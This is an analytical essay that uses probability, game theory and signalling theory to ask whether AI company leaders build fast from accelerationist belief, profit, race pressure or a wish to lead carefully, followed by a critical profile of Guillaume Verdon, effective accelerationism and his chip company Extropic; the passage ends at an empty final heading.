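An official who fears China and an accelerationist will often support the same bills. The heads of AI companies are also hard to tell apart by their actions, since nearly all of them raise as much money and buy as many chips as they can, and release new models every few months. The accelerationists among them can be identified only in situations where people with different beliefs would act differently.

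### Four reasons to build quickly

Accelerationist doctrine is one reason to build AI fast. Profit is a more ordinary one and requires no view about society. A founder may also be in a race, expecting rivals to go ahead regardless and thinking that stopping alone would only mean losing. Or a founder may believe that very powerful AI will arrive soon whoever builds it, and that the world will be safer if a careful company gets there first.

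The belief in a careful leader is easy to confuse with the race dynamic, because both start from the expectation that rivals will not stop. A 2026 article from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai summarizes Anthropic's reasoning that a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. Someone who merely feels trapped in the race would agree, but someone who believes in a careful leader also claims that their own company will use the lead better than its rivals would. A founder interested only in profit would also be happy for regulators to believe that claim.

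Some writers explain the speed of AI development without reference to anyone's beliefs. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, attributes the failure of calls for a moratorium to structural forces. Investors have put enormous sums into a few companies that control most of the world's computing power, and they expect a return from those companies' access to billions of people's data. El Louadi borrows the economist David McWilliams's phrase "digital lettuce" for the chips, which lose value quickly as better ones appear. Almost any chief executive whose company owned billions of dollars' worth of ageing chips would hurry to use them.

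*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which each competitor decides how much to invest. As long as rivals keep advancing, investing a little more may always bring a little more advantage, which pushes spending towards the most that anyone can afford. Whether this happens depends on the model's input values.

Structural explanations account well for the speed of the industry as a whole, but less well for differences between companies under the same pressures.

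### An example with invented numbers

Probability theory offers a way to weigh an act as evidence of belief. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 founders of AI companies are accelerationists, so the starting probability for any one of them is 0.2. If 95 per cent of the accelerationists and 90 per cent of the others raise money from investors, then 19 accelerationists and 72 others have raised money. The probability that one of these 91 founders is an accelerationist is 19/91, or about 0.21, so learning that a founder has raised money increases the estimate by about 0.01.

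An act against a founder's own interest can be evidence of belief. Suppose a government proposes a licence for AI developers that the founder's company could easily afford and its smaller competitors could not, and the founder campaigns against it, arguing that it would slow the technology down. Suppose also that 60 per cent of accelerationists would do this and 10 per cent of other founders. In a group of 20 accelerationists and 80 others, 12 accelerationists and 8 others would then campaign against the licence, so the probability that the founder is an accelerationist rises to 12/20, or 0.6.

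How much an act changes the probability depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 6 for the campaign against the licence and only about 1.06 for raising money. An act that nearly every accelerationist performs is poor evidence if nearly everyone else performs it too. Even if ten funding rounds were independent evidence, they would raise the probability only to about 0.3. They are not independent, because whatever led the founder to the first round probably led to the other nine.

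Arguments about a founder's motives are often about the 10 per cent, the assumed share of founders without the doctrine who would have campaigned against the licence anyway. A critic might say that the campaign brought the founder admiring press and eager recruits, so that 40 per cent of founders without the doctrine would have done the same. The probability that the founder holds the doctrine is then 12/44, or about 0.27, and the campaign is only slight evidence of belief rather than strong evidence.

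### Two companies in a race

The race dynamic is especially hard to tell apart from accelerationism, as a small game shows. Two companies each choose to go slow or fast without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs, also invented, represent everything the companies care about, including safety. Company A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
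| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B goes slow, A gets 3 by going slow and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by going slow and 1 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go fast and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had gone slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI industry in July.

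*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a version for rival states, in which a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. If the multiple is 1 and the two capabilities are 10 and 8, the leading state's security is 2. If it alone gives up 3 units of capability for safety, its security falls to minus 1, but if both states give up 3 units, its security stays at 2. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was describing the one-sided case when he said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

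A company that believes in speed will develop fast, but so may one that would prefer both it and its rival to slow down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, in one round, a player who develops unsafely scores 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one. A player who develops safely scores 1 against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Unsafe development scores higher whatever the opponent does, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma. But in this game, which game theorists call Deadlock, both players also score higher when both develop unsafely than when both develop safely, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both would do better by cooperating. An onlooker who sees two companies going fast cannot tell which of the two games they are playing.

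The researchers then add the risk that unsafe development will cost a player everything. Over a whole race, two players who always choose safety can each expect 59 points. Two who never choose it can each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. The two strategies are equally good when the chance of disaster is about 13 per cent. Below that level the players gain by racing together, and above it they are in a dilemma. So a believer in speed and a reluctant racer may want the same things and differ only in how dangerous they think AI is.

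The experiment's main finding was that falling behind drives unsafe development. A company that hurries only when a rival is ahead is therefore probably responding to the race, while one that goes just as fast with a comfortable lead has some other reason for its speed.

### What choices reveal

In 1938, Paul Samuelson started a research programme, now known as revealed preference theory, that tried to replace unobservable wants with consistent patterns in what people choose. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes its boldest form, in which a preference is nothing more than such a pattern. If a shopper regularly takes pears when she could have had apples for the same price, she prefers pears, and there is nothing further to find out about her preference. By this standard, everyone who builds AI fast prefers fast AI development.

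The economist Amartya Sen began his long criticism of the idea that choices reveal preferences in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* repeats one of his examples, in which a guest leaves the last apple in the bowl. The guest may like apples very much but leave it to be polite.

In his later essay "Rational Fools", Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment, as the philosopher Daniel Little explains in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012). Someone who tries to stop torture because news of it sickens them acts from sympathy, while someone who is not upset by the news but tries to stop torture because they think it wrong acts from commitment. People who act from commitment may choose something that does not make them better off. Sen concluded that observers cannot measure commitment from choices alone and must also use introspection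 and discussion.

Inferring people's preferences from their choices also requires knowing their beliefs. Beck uses the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream, so her choice doesn't show that she likes wasabi. Similarly, a founder who thinks advanced AI is harmless and a founder who thinks it is deadly but unavoidable may place the same order for chips. The economist Timur Kuran offers a closer parallel in *Private and Public Preferences*. Someone who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a new government and may only think it dangerous to stay out of the riot.

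Defenders of revealed preference theory reply that Sen's objections do not undermine it, because it does not deny that people have motives (Hédoin, 2016, *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*). The theory may be good enough for predicting how many chips a company will buy next year. But it is little help in predicting what the company would do under an international agreement that does not yet exist, since the company has never faced such a choice.

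### An offer to slow down together

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, explains why the moves in a prisoner's dilemma reveal so little about the players' preferences. Each player chooses only a move, not one of the four outcomes, so an onlooker cannot learn how the players rank the outcomes they did not reach. Given a direct choice between cooperating together and defecting together, they would choose cooperation.

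For AI companies, the closest equivalent to that direct choice would be an offer to slow down together, enforced by inspections and penalties. A company that races only because its competitors do should accept, while one that believes in speed should refuse even if every competitor signed, including the Chinese companies.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a way to measure how much a player wants an agreement. In its model, two governments each decide whether to pause or advance their AI programmes. The most that either will pay for verification depends on how much better it does under mutual restraint than in an open race. For the two companies in the payoff table, restraint is worth 2 more than a race (3 minus 1). For players in a single round of Deadlock, it is worth 1 less (1 minus 2), so they would pay nothing to have an agreement checked. A company's attitude to inspectors may therefore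 reveal more about whether it wants an agreement than its speeches about pace do.

Each of the four explanations predicts something different about such an offer, and about two other situations.

| Why the company builds fast | An enforceable offer to slow down together | A licence that mainly hurts smaller rivals | A comfortable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist doctrine | Refuses, whoever else signs | Opposes it | Keeps going at full speed |
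| Profit | Accepts or refuses, depending on costs and sales | Supports it | Slows down if speed costs more than it earns |
| Race dynamic | Accepts, if it can check the others | Supports it if it slows serious rivals | Slows down |
| Belief in a careful leader | Accepts, but wants to stay in front | Supports it if it thinks the rivals careless | Spends some of the lead on safety |

Profit is the hardest of the four to identify. A slowdown might save a company the cost of its next model or stop its sales from growing. Founders can also have mixed motives, and one who wants both money and a new society will follow the stronger motive when the two conflict.

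By September 2026 nobody had made the industry an enforceable offer, but that month its leaders had to say publicly whether they would like one. Amodei had just published a plan for a coordinated slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on Saturday 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace.

Huamani (2026) collected the answers in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all gave some support, on different terms. Hassabis had already proposed an industry-funded standards body, while Nadella warned against leaving control to "a handful of entities". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should ensure the safety of its own models and already had good reason to because it faced "significant liability". Jensen Huang, whose company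 Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, said market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws".

These refusals are weak evidence of accelerationism. Huang could expect to lose sales in a slowdown, so a profit motive predicts his answer just as well as doctrine does. Both men argue that companies have sufficient incentives to be careful, which is an ordinary free-market view. Still, neither man sounds like someone racing reluctantly, who would be more likely to object that the offer could not be enforced than that it was unnecessary. Structural factors also do not easily explain why Zuckerberg and Hassabis gave opposite answers, since Meta and Google both earn most of their revenue from advertising and spend heavily on AI.

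The favourable answers are little better as evidence of belief, because agreeing with a plan that nobody can enforce carries almost no risk. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading laboratories could in theory slow down at any time, but lists competition, profit and pushback from Trump among the obstacles.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had made the same point more bluntly in July, when employees and chief executives of rival AI companies signed a joint letter about pacing AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes him as replying, "They could just stop." The race game offers a reason they might not, since a company that stops alone gets 0 and companies that stop together get 3. But those payoffs are no excuse for failing to help make a joint slowdown possible.

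Fortune (2026) reports that the July letter did not ask any company to slow down yet, but called on Washington to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they "don't want a pause". They wanted a pause to be possible. People in a prisoner's dilemma would want that option, but a convinced believer in speed would have no reason to ask for it.

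### Signals that cost something

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how people can convince others of something they know about themselves. His main example was education. Suppose employers pay graduates 2 units more than other workers, and the effort of earning a degree is equivalent to losing 1 unit of pay for an able student and 3 for a less able one. Only the able student finds the degree worthwhile, so an employer can treat it as proof of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful. According to the Nobel Prize's *A. Michael Spence*, later researchers have used the same idea to explain how companies may use dividends to show investors that they are profitable. David Autor writes in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* that such signals can be wasteful, because the information may be worth less to society than the resources used to convey it.

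The degree works as a signal because it is harder for one student to get than for the other. If it were easy for both, both would get it and the employer would learn nothing. Similarly, a founder who works a hundred hours a week makes a large sacrifice, but so do many founders of food-delivery companies. An act is evidence of accelerationism only if people who don't hold the doctrine would find the sacrifice too great.

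CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 brief. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will lose something if they back down or break their word, and it distinguishes four kinds. A company ties its hands when it publicly promises to test its models, because it will look bad if it does not. It accepts sunk costs when it spends money at the outset, for example on testing facilities. Installment costs come later, as when a company agrees to continuing inspection. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can recover them over time. For example, a company that funds research into models people can understand better may recover the cost because such models may also sell better.

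Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of sincerity, because a company interested only in profit might pay them too. Continuing inspection is stronger evidence, since the company keeps paying for it after press attention fades. Any signal can also lose its value, as a safety pledge does once every company has signed one and nobody checks compliance. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends asking how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for, how its meaning depends on context, and how bad incentives change that meaning.

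In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were preparing for expected share offerings. The pause looks sincere because a delay before an offering is expensive. Profit could also explain it, since a serious accident just before the offering would have been even more expensive and some investors like prudent management. OpenAI later said that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts, which is harder to explain by the share price. Anthropic's delay of a training run later that year raises the same questions about motive.

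Investors risk real money, but they expect to get it back with a profit, so an investment is a less costly signal of belief than it appears. Buying shares in an AI company mainly shows that the buyer expects their price to rise. Somebody who expects a war may buy shares in an arms manufacturer without wanting the war. An investment is better evidence of belief when the investor knowingly accepts a lower return, or gives up a profitable holding, for the sake of the cause.

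### Advertising and its audiences

A technology company advertises to several audiences at once. Investors want to hear that the product will be immensely powerful and that the company will dominate the market. Researchers the company hopes to recruit want important work, and many also want to hear that the company takes the dangers seriously. Regulators want to hear that the company is responsible, and some also respond to warnings about China. The same founder can therefore sound like an accelerationist to investors and a doomer to legislators without changing beliefs.

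The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow mocks the "mind-control ray" that, in his view, Zuckerberg has been selling to investors. He means the inflated claim that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. Doug Belshaw repeats the example in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. A citizen may find the claim alarming, while an investor sees it as a reason to buy shares.

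A statement is better evidence of belief when the audience does not want to hear it. A founder loses some goodwill by telling investors that the company may have to give up revenue for safety, or by telling a safety conference that the fears are nonsense. A text analysis of AI executives has to account for the audience of each text, or it will partly measure what the listeners wanted to hear.

### Warnings as marketing

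Many critics think the industry's warnings about catastrophe are themselves advertising. A warning that a product could end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. These critics often use the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined for criticism that takes a seller's inflated claims at face value and only turns the hope into fear. Vice applied the idea to AI, saying that people make such claims "when they're selling something".

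The Next Web describes a related suspicion that big laboratories publish safety letters to raise barriers to entry for smaller competitors. After Amodei's September appeal, an article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), asked whether it was a safety pause or a strategic retreat.

If the warnings about AI were only marketing, the people with most to gain from exciting investors should be the loudest. Yet Huang, who would profit from almost any excitement about AI, plays the danger down, as does Zuckerberg. Branding may explain part of what Anthropic says, since it presents itself as cautious while Nvidia presents itself as confident. But it does not explain why employees of competing companies signed the same letter in July, or why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn the public, since he no longer had an AI company to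 promote. The warnings also irritated a White House eager to keep its lead over China, which a marketing department would have wanted to avoid.

Vinsel's original complaint was also aimed mainly at critics of technology companies, who he thought believed too much of what the companies claim about their power over people. One of these critics was the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff, who writes about how technology companies profit from personal data. This causes a problem for El Louadi, who criticizes talk of existential risk as hype and an "ideological distraction" from the growing power of a few companies. To make that case he relies on Zuboff, whom Vinsel accuses of exaggerating what such companies can do.

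El Louadi's argument also depends on his claim, made in November 2025, that AI showed no sign of the self-improvement that the warnings describe. By September 2026 Axios was describing AI as beginning to speed up its own development, and OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". El Louadi may still be right that warnings distract the public from the concentration of power. But sincere warnings can have that effect too, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it is insincere.

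### Too much suspicion

The opposite mistake is to explain away every sincere statement as self-interest. In *The Limits of Critique*, the literary scholar Rita Felski (2015) describes suspicion as the pervasive "mood and method" of criticism in her field. Sen found a similar habit in economics. The abstract of *Rational fools* calls it "definitional egoism". The economist assumes that people always pursue their own interest, then treats whatever they choose as proof. Nobody could act unselfishly under this definition, so calling an act selfish gives no information about it.

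Critics of technology leaders sometimes argue in the same way. If an executive asks for regulation, they say he wants to shut out competitors. If he opposes it, they say he is greedy, and if he keeps quiet, they say he has something to hide. This reasoning treats every act as equally likely from a sincere person and an insincere one. In the example of the 100 founders, the likelihood ratio would then always be 1, and nothing the founder did would change the estimate.

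Anyone who calls an executive insincere should be able to name something a sincere executive would have done differently. Words can also help show whether an executive is sincere, despite the reasons to discount them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that people struggle to be believed when others know they have a reason to lie. The strength of that reason varies over a career, so a remark in an old email to a friend, written before its author had a company to promote, may be better evidence than a dozen keynote speeches, though only of what the author believed at the time.

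## Guillaume Verdon and effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist who used to work on quantum computing for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He helped found effective accelerationism and wrote down its doctrine, so he is the entrepreneur most likely to be an accelerationist in the full sense. For a year and a half he argued for accelerationism under a pseudonym, while almost nobody knew that he was also starting a chip company. His posts from that time show what a founder wrote when he had little to gain from putting his name to it.

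### A joke label

Verdon opened the Twitter account "Beff Jezos" during the pandemic. In July 2026, the documentary maker John Greer asked him about the pseudonym on *Manifold*, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. Verdon said he had felt watched at Google, and that the limits on what he could say were beginning to limit what he thought. The name gave him cover because people would guess that he worked at Amazon. He also wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his rank.

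Verdon met his fellow founders in Twitter's live audio rooms, where between five and twenty people talked at three or four in the morning. They bonded over mocking effective altruists. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript on diyhpl.us of a conversation from early 2023, Verdon credits a member called Zesty with the name "effective accelerationism", a parody of "effective altruism". Verdon, Zesty and two others, bayeslord and creatine_cycle, launched the movement under pseudonyms in May 2022. The New Atlantis quotes the political scientist Samo Burja, who said that accelerationism was now "just a buzzword".

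The founders had more serious motives than the joke suggests. Verdon said that physics had pulled him out of nihilism, and that he had seen talented friends sink into depression after reading about AI catastrophe. Bayeslord was afraid of surveillance. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a paper on inventions that might let a few people destroy civilization, and had discussed worldwide monitoring and world government as ways to prevent it. Bayeslord took the paper seriously from the start, and thought such a regime more likely after the pandemic and once Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded effective altruism, was gaining political influence. (Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud.)

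According to Bayeslord, the founders kept their doctrine short because they had no time for 50,000-word rebuttals, and they realized only later that being hard to pin down had reduced the "attack surface area". Verdon called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", meaning an idea built to spread. Because the doctrine spelled out so little, admirers and critics could each find what they expected in it.

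*Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023), published in Forbes on 1 December 2023, identified Jezos as Verdon, partly through an analysis of his voice. The account had 67,100 followers by then, according to Studio Dirt, and its admirers included Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Elon Musk. Verdon told the journalist, Emily Baker-White, that anyone who wants to create an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. Fortune (2023) noted that few people had known before that month that the founder of a secretive AI hardware company ran the account.

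### Life as a way of using energy

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published on 10 July 2022, is the fullest statement of the doctrine. It begins with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation", a proposed explanation of why matter organizes itself into living things.

The theory rests on a result about entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. The Crooks fluctuation theorem compares the probability that a process happens with the probability that it runs in reverse:

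P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^ω

Here ω is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If ω is 1, the process is 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and if ω is 10, it is about 22,000 times as likely. Any process visible to the eye produces far more entropy than that, which is why eggs break and never reassemble.

England applied this to matter that receives energy from outside, as the early Earth did from the sun. Occasionally a clump of molecules takes a shape that absorbs energy well and gives it off as heat. Giving off the heat produces entropy, so the clump is unlikely to return to its old shape. Over a long time these changes accumulate, and matter comes to look well adapted to its energy source.

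Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case, because things that copy themselves use up more energy. They describe intelligence as a faster kind of adaptation, which finds useful patterns within a lifetime rather than over many generations, and companies and states as "meta-organisms" made of many people.

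This goes further than Crooks's theorem, which compares a process with its own reversal. Comparing two different futures also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each of them from its current state, and a future that would use enormous amounts of energy may be almost unreachable. Jezos and bayeslord also base their physics on turning energy into entropy, but describe the movement's goal as turning energy into "utility". Producing entropy faster is not necessarily progress, since a forest fire produces it much faster than the forest does.

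Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, and he told Hsu that climbing it "is our destiny". The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale in 1964 to rank civilizations by the energy they use. In a common version, a civilization that uses P watts scores (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, for a score of about 0.73. A score of 1 would take 500 times as much power, and a score of 2 would take 10^26 watts, about the output of a star.

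### Markets as a search

Jezos and bayeslord describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that searches for new sources of energy and wealth. Companies try things, and the ones that find something useful attract money. The two argue that regulators cannot steer this search because their information is poor and their models are simple, and that regulators' need for predictability leads them to suppress the variety the search depends on.

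They support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose that half the firms in an industry stand still while the other half, equally large at first, grow 20 per cent a year. Average growth in the first year is 10 per cent. The growing firms then make up more of the industry, so the average rises to 10.9 per cent in the second year and 11.8 per cent in the third. If every firm had grown by 10 per cent a year, the average would have stayed at 10 per cent.

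The arithmetic is sound, but "fitness" in it means only growth. A firm that grows by dumping its waste in a river counts as fitter than its clean competitor. The theorem also assumes that a failure harms only those who fail, whereas people who fear advanced AI worry about a failure that would harm everyone.

Hsu, who is sympathetic to Verdon, raised this on the doomers' behalf, saying they would accept as much variety as they could get if the worst outcomes were made as unlikely as possible. Verdon answered that the two can't be combined, because the rare great successes come from the same unpredictable extremes as the disasters. He compared caution to keeping money out of the stock market, which keeps it safe but stops it from growing.

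Successful investors, however, avoid staking everything. A gambler who bets all his money each round, with a 90 per cent chance of doubling it and a 10 per cent chance of losing it all, has a high average return but only about a 35 per cent chance of having any money left after ten rounds. The good and bad extremes also don't always come together. Governments confine the smallpox virus to two laboratories, for example, and vaccine research has continued without much trouble.

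### Many AIs instead of one

Verdon accepts that AI could be dangerous. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in capability, since whoever has much better AI than everyone else could predict and manipulate them. He fears a "singleton", a single AI or authority with no rivals, and imagines one controlled by a world government that can manufacture consent to anything. To prevent this, he wants to spread AI as widely as possible through open-source models, a right to "synthetic speech" modelled on the First Amendment, and a right to own computing power modelled on the Second.

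Many people in AI safety share Verdon's fear of concentrated power, but competition might not keep the AIs evenly matched. Verdon tells people to "accelerate or die" because those who fall behind fade out, and a race like that tends to end with few competitors. Even a lasting balance among AIs might not protect human beings. The European powers balanced one another for much of the nineteenth century, which did little for the people they colonized.

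Verdon and Hsu argue that stopping dangerous AI in one country is useless if another continues, so a ban needs a world government, and one that controlled AI would attract tyrants. But in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and they managed it by treaty. Verdon objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because bombs have no use, but that objection does not apply to those gases, which were useful. He could reply that an AI project is easier to hide and more tempting than a factory using the banned gases, and he does predict that the United States and China would both cheat on a pause.

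### The will of the universe

Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". One reader replied in the comments under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. He spends the appointment explaining the chemistry of decay. His chemistry may be correct, but it gives him no reason to let her die.

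The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a description of what happens cannot by itself show what ought to happen. An argument from thermodynamics to a duty to build faster therefore needs a further premise about what is worth having.

Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" gives people who want to survive a reason to adapt, if those who stop adapting die out. Hsu asked him what he says to people who are attached to their "ape body" and would take no comfort in successors much better than humans. Verdon said that he understood this attachment, which evolution had produced, but that one had to step out of the game and look at the whole. However, someone who takes that view no longer has their own survival as a reason to accelerate. The threat of dying out moves only people who still care about surviving themselves, and they would see a future without humans as a defeat.

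He also says that nobody has the power to stop progress. In the same conversation he describes how the doomers could stop it, by setting up a world government under which technology stagnates until an asteroid hits. The two statements are consistent if progress is inevitable only in the long run and somewhere in the universe, and Verdon does allow for "fluctuations". But then physics does not guarantee anything about this civilization, and whether hurrying will help it last longer is an open question.

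### Survival or happiness

Verdon answers Hume's difficulty most directly by proposing a new definition of the good. He contrasts it with hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. He attributes this view to effective altruists, though many of them do not hold it, and he told Hsu he was not sure that all of them do. He thinks it leads to slot machines, addictive videos and a "strange obsession" with the welfare of farmed shrimp.

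Verdon describes pain as the body's rough estimate that it may be about to die. He argues that it would be better to measure survival directly instead, by how much free energy a living system captures and how long it lasts. Physics can measure both, whereas he says suffering is "not even an objective thing".

That may be a fair account of why animals evolved pain, but it does not explain why pain is bad. Withholding anaesthetic from a patient would be wrong even if the operation put them in no danger. Energy capture can be measured objectively, but so can the height of a building, and that does not make either of them a goal.

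In practice e/acc resembles effective altruism more than the insults suggest. Verdon advises young people to work out where they could do most to move civilization up the Kardashev scale, and to go there. He says he left quantum computing because his life was short and he could have a greater effect elsewhere. Effective altruists choose careers in much the same way, though they maximize a different quantity. If the survival of civilization is what counts, extinction is the worst thing that can happen, as effective altruists who worry about AI have been saying. They disagree with Verdon about probabilities, which thermodynamics does not settle. He thinks tyranny and stagnation are more likely than AI to end civilization, and they think AI is more likely.

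### Land and Verdon

Verdon acknowledges a debt to Nick Land, whose theory of capitalism as a runaway process is the source of the strongest form of the five claims. Jezos and bayeslord credit Land in a footnote with the idea of capitalism as intelligence, and in 2026 Verdon called himself "Landian" in that respect. Verdon also explains nearly everything by "hyperstition", a word from Land's research unit at Warwick for fictions that make themselves come true. He thinks that people who dwell on AI catastrophe make it more likely. Expectations sometimes work that way, but aircraft engineers routinely think about crashes and have made them rare.

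| Claim | Land | Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 | Verdon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop | Yes: commerce and industry excite each other | Yes: capitalism captures energy and uses it to grow | Yes: systems get smarter to secure resources, then use these to secure more |
| The speeding up | Yes, though the process needs nobody's consent | Yes, as a stated goal | Yes: "accelerate or die" |
| The harm done by brakes | Yes: regulation, welfare, democracy | Yes: over-regulation and central control | Yes, but a little central steering is acceptable |
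| The break with the present order | Yes: the singularity | Yes: the "technocapital singularity" | Yes: machine life, merged minds, settlement of space |
| The dispensability of the human | Yes: humanity is a temporary host | Mostly: "no particular allegiance" to biological life | In part: he hopes for symbiosis but gives humans no special weight |

Land describes a process that grows for the sake of growth, and he offers no consolation to the people inside it. Verdon is more optimistic. He expects longer lives, cheap energy and cures for diseases, and believes the laws of nature favor progress.

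They also disagree about politics. Land counts central banking among the brakes. Verdon now cites the Federal Reserve as a model of tolerable government because it controls one variable and leaves the rest to companies. He would eventually accept some regulation of AI along those lines, but thinks having none is best for now. In 2022 he and bayeslord were excited by the investor Balaji Srinivasan's "network states", online communities that would compete for members and capital, an idea close to the "free exit" that Land admired. But Verdon lists the destruction of democracy among the dangers of concentrated AI, whereas Land would hardly consider it a danger.

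Members of the movement disagree about whether humans may be replaced. The notes describe only "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" as post-humanist, in that they expect intelligence to move into non-biological bodies in order to reach the stars. The notes also claim that nobody need fear unconscious machines taking over, because conscious ones will have an evolutionary advantage. They give no evidence for such an advantage, and bacteria have thrived without any sign of consciousness.

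In the 2023 conversation, Andreessen said that most accelerationists want to break things, while he wanted more growth because stagnation was making people poorer and politics worse. He asked whether that was e/acc. "Nailed it," Verdon replied. Andreessen's summary covers speeding up and the harm of slowing down, but not leaving humanity behind. By accepting it as complete, Verdon made room for many people who would reject his own view, so the label "e/acc" on someone's profile is little evidence that they accept the fifth claim.

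Three years later Verdon sounded gentler. He wanted to avoid a war between people and machines, and expected some humans to edit their genes, some to merge with computers and some to do neither. But he wanted human culture to adjust to the persistence of machines, and said he was at peace with all of these futures. He does not want humans to disappear, but none of his principles would make their disappearance a loss as long as something intelligent carried on.

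Land has expressed support for e/acc, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because in his theory anyone who advances acceleration is useful, including people who misunderstand it.

### What Extropic makes

Verdon founded Extropic in 2022 with Trevor McCourt, who had also worked on quantum computing at Google. Generative AI depends on chance, since a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Ordinary chips use energy to suppress the random jitter of electrons, then more energy to imitate randomness, while Extropic's product uses the jitter as its source of randomness.

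The basic unit is the "pbit", a circuit that flickers between 0 and 1 and can be set to favour one of them. Connected pbits influence one another and together produce samples from a complicated distribution. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) calls the result a thermodynamic sampling unit and acknowledges that academics have had designs for such devices for decades. The idea did not come from e/acc, and other companies also work on thermodynamic computing. *Communications of the ACM* treats it as a promising way to cut wasted energy.

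Extropic raised $14.1 million in a seed round led by the venture firm Kindred, Data Center Dynamics reported. Deep Tech Week dates the round to December 2023, the month Forbes revealed Verdon's identity, and lists Srinivasan among the individual investors. The company's first prototype used superconductors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors*, but it has since moved to ordinary silicon.

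By late 2026 Extropic had shipped rather little. It produced a test chip, the X0, in early 2025. That autumn it released the XTR-0, a board that connects X0 chips to a conventional processor so researchers can experiment. *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) describes the board as the company's first hardware product. In summer 2026 Extropic (2026) announced the Z1, its first production-scale chip, and released Torx, a programming framework, after customers asked how to program its hardware. The company offers early access in 2027 to a Z1 card with more than four million pbits (Extropic, *Thermodynamic Hardware*).

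Extropic's claims about efficiency are still mostly forecasts. Its *Z1T* (2026) advertises a more than hundredfold gain over graphics processors when running models similar to those behind chatbots. That figure is based on estimates for a system in which conventional chips do part of the work, and it compares the system with Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Verdon spoke to *Manifold* of "10,000 times more intelligence per watt". The two numbers may refer to different tasks, but the gap between them shows that the product's performance is unsettled.

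On 29 July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, to scale up the Z1 and have an American factory make its successor. The sum is more than five times the seed round, and it would come from the sort of institution that Verdon had just told *Manifold* was "arguably the worst at policymaking". He and bayeslord had written in 2022 that the free market should discover the uses of new technologies. Almost any chip company would take the money, and Verdon likes this administration's AI policy, but according to his theory governments are bad at picking a technology and funding its manufacture.

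### Doctrine or brand

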